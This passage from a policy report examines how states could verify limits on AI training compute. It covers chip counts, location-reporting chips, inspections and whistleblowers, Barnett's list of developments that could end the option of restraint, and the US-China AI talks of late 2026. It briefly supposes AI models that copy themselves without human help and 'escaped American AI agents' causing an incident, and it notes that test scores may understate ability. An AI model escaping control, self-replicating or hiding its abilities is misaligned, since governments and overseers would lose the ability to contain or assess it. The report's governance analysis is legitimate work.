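The count would have to be extremely accurate. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's higher estimate. If inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 160,000 could carry out nine 100-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each at once. Even at 99.9%, the missing chips would be almost enough for one such run. Some of the missing chips would be broken or poorly recorded, so a gap in the count wouldn't prove cheating.

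Chips sold before an agreement are the hardest to trace, especially smuggled ones, which may have left no records. Barnett also worries that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. He thinks tracking new production would be much easier.

New chips could help by reporting their own location. In one design, a chip replies to signals from servers around the world, and a fast reply shows the chip is near the server that sent the signal, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip signs each reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so the method depends on making chips much harder to tamper with.

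Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong in combination. Suppose satellites, power records, customs data and insiders each have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden site within a year. If these chances are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one method will expose it. But they may not be independent, since a state that can hide a site from one method may also be able to hide it from the others. A 100-day training run could also finish before anyone noticed.

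Insiders could reveal more than the other three, since they may know what a secret project has achieved. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent an American programme that rewards financial whistleblowers. After Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, three whistleblowers received $83 million. An engineer who exposed a secret state project would run a far greater risk than a banker. Regular private interviews would at least give each researcher a chance to talk without approaching an inspector, and inspectors could look for contradictions between the researchers' accounts.

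### What could start now and what needs years of work

| Tool | Readiness | What it shows about compute | What it shows about capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites, energy, customs and financial data | In use for other purposes | Large sites and purchases | Almost nothing |
| Inspections and chip counts | Could start now, with the host's consent | How many chips a site has | Only an upper limit on training runs |
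| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Could start now, with uncertain results | Possible hidden sites or runs | What staff have seen models do |
| Location reports from chips | Need chips with better security | Where chips are | Nothing |
| Limits on links between chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Whether chips can join a large run | Nothing directly |
| Monitoring devices on or beside chips | Prototypes | What the chips are running | Little, without separate tests |
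| Re-running work in a shared data centre | Needs a new facility and more research | Whether the operator's records are true | Little, without separate tests |
| Secure testing of models | Simple versions are close | Little | Test scores, which may understate ability |

The three main proposals overlap on most of this but differ in optimism. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about an agreement needed quickly, because they think intrusive inspections can often replace missing technology. They still expect most of their tools to take years to develop.

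Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are human: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think states could set up the human layers with relatively little preparation, but that determined cheats could probably get round the technical ones until researchers have improved and tested them.

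The proposals also cover different sites. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so their plans have to cover small sites too. If that assumption is right, inspecting only the largest sites would leave a serious gap. Companies already train single models across several regions, so it seems wise to plan for that possibility.

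Their agreement on the basic approach is weaker evidence than it looks because the teams overlap. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford and RAND papers.

Their timetables may also be optimistic. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device, a secure processor attached to each chip, in under two years, and could then fit it to existing chips. In 2026, Barnett wrote that chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

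### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided it was too dangerous. He assumes an agreement that bans training above a compute limit. States would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would undermine the limit. People could keep using existing models, which he assumes are not catastrophically dangerous.

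He identifies 15 developments that would make such an agreement harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each:

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
| --- | --- |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving. New methods, or more computing at the time of use, make small training runs dangerous. Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model. Someone releases such a model. Someone releases a model that can run and copy itself without human help |
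| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips become too scattered to track. Chip production spreads. Training across many sites improves. Restrictions on research fail. Society comes to depend on AI. Geopolitical changes make cooperation harder |
| Reversible | Developers evade chip monitoring. AI companies gain too much political influence. States refuse inspections. States lack a credible way to enforce the rules |

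The developments in the first row involve ideas or software, which no one can reliably take back once people have copied them. Political obstacles are easier to undo, since a government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year. But a refusal can do permanent damage if someone trains a dangerous model in the meantime.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some depend on a broad definition of danger. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop a directly harmful model. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, so a government using his definition would have to ask whether such a model already exists. He acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure this.

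Barnett wants governments to act early because they may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it. Critics could reply that acting early would restrict a useful technology without good evidence of danger. But his immediate proposals are fairly modest. Governments would track chips, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it, and keep chip production concentrated. They might also station inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. These steps would help governments judge how advanced a lab was even if they never imposed a limit.

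Stopping a project also requires a response to violations. Barnett accepts that states might need military force in extreme cases, which would bring back the dangers of sabotage. Another option is to design chips that stop working without authorisation. Whoever controlled the authorisation could abuse it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of this power. As a last resort, Barnett says, states could switch off their AI chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. This is the easiest arrangement to check, but states would lose the benefits of every model that runs on those chips.

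### Why states might refuse

Governments and companies would worry that inspectors might be spies. An inspector who learned how a lab had improved its training could help a rival catch up, and a badly designed monitoring device could leak the model. Limits on the links between chips reduce this risk because they reveal no code. More detailed checks need better technology or more trust.

Military sites are even harder to inspect, but there are precedents. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. Barnett cites the later START treaties as another case of deeply distrustful rivals accepting invasive checks. But AI training is harder to check than missiles, which inspectors can count, because a chip running a banned training program looks the same as one serving customers.

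States could exempt military sites and use satellite images, power supplies and purchase records to estimate how many chips those sites hold. That would make an agreement easier to sign, but it would leave a gap, because a military data centre with enough chips can train a frontier model as well as a commercial one can.

Some countries would stay out of an agreement. Barnett thinks economic or diplomatic pressure could deal with a few of them, especially if the United States and China brought in their allies. Most AI chips are in American data centres, so an agreement with only a few members could cover much of the world's capacity. But smaller countries are quickly gaining chips, and a country outside the agreement with enough chips could train a banned model.

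A limit might also outlast the reason for it. It could make sense while nobody knows how to control very capable AI, but hold back medical research once scientists have solved that problem. Established companies might lobby to keep it because it protects them from new competitors. An expiry date would help. The first START arms treaty, for example, had one and lapsed in 2009 after 15 years. But states might spend the final years preparing to race.

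A fixed compute limit can become too strict, but it can also become too loose as better methods let developers do more with the same compute. An agreement would therefore need a procedure for tightening or lifting the limit. A limit based on log-perplexity, like the one Pachocki proposed, would be tied more closely to the model's performance, but inspectors would need access to the model to check it.

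### The American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The United States and China held their first formal AI dialogue under the second Trump administration in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Earlier that month, China's foreign ministry rejected American AI companies' calls to slow development and warned against spreading panic, according to 观察者网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险* (2026).

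The two governments then agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The quoted passages don't mention limits or inspections.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests could make claims about capability easier to compare. But a country can explain how it tests models without revealing its results or letting anyone else run the tests.

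Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

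Such a promise would be unusually hard to check. Of the agreements they think are possible, Harack and colleagues rate those on AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable, with only limited verification even after five years of work. An inspector could read an army's rules but would struggle to tell whether an officer had seriously considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

Trump has sent mixed signals about going further. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the summit he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". VOA reports that he has also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so he would find it difficult to accept an international inspection body.

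In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was developing its own. If China succeeds, it will have a separate supply chain, and a future agreement to track chips will depend more on Chinese cooperation.

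The governments scheduled another round of AI talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. By the time of the Shenzhen summit, neither government had announced any inspections, chip accounting or compute limits. If Beijing mistook a break-in by escaped American AI agents for sabotage, Washington could still use the incident channel to quickly explain what had happened, but Beijing would have no agreed way to check the explanation.
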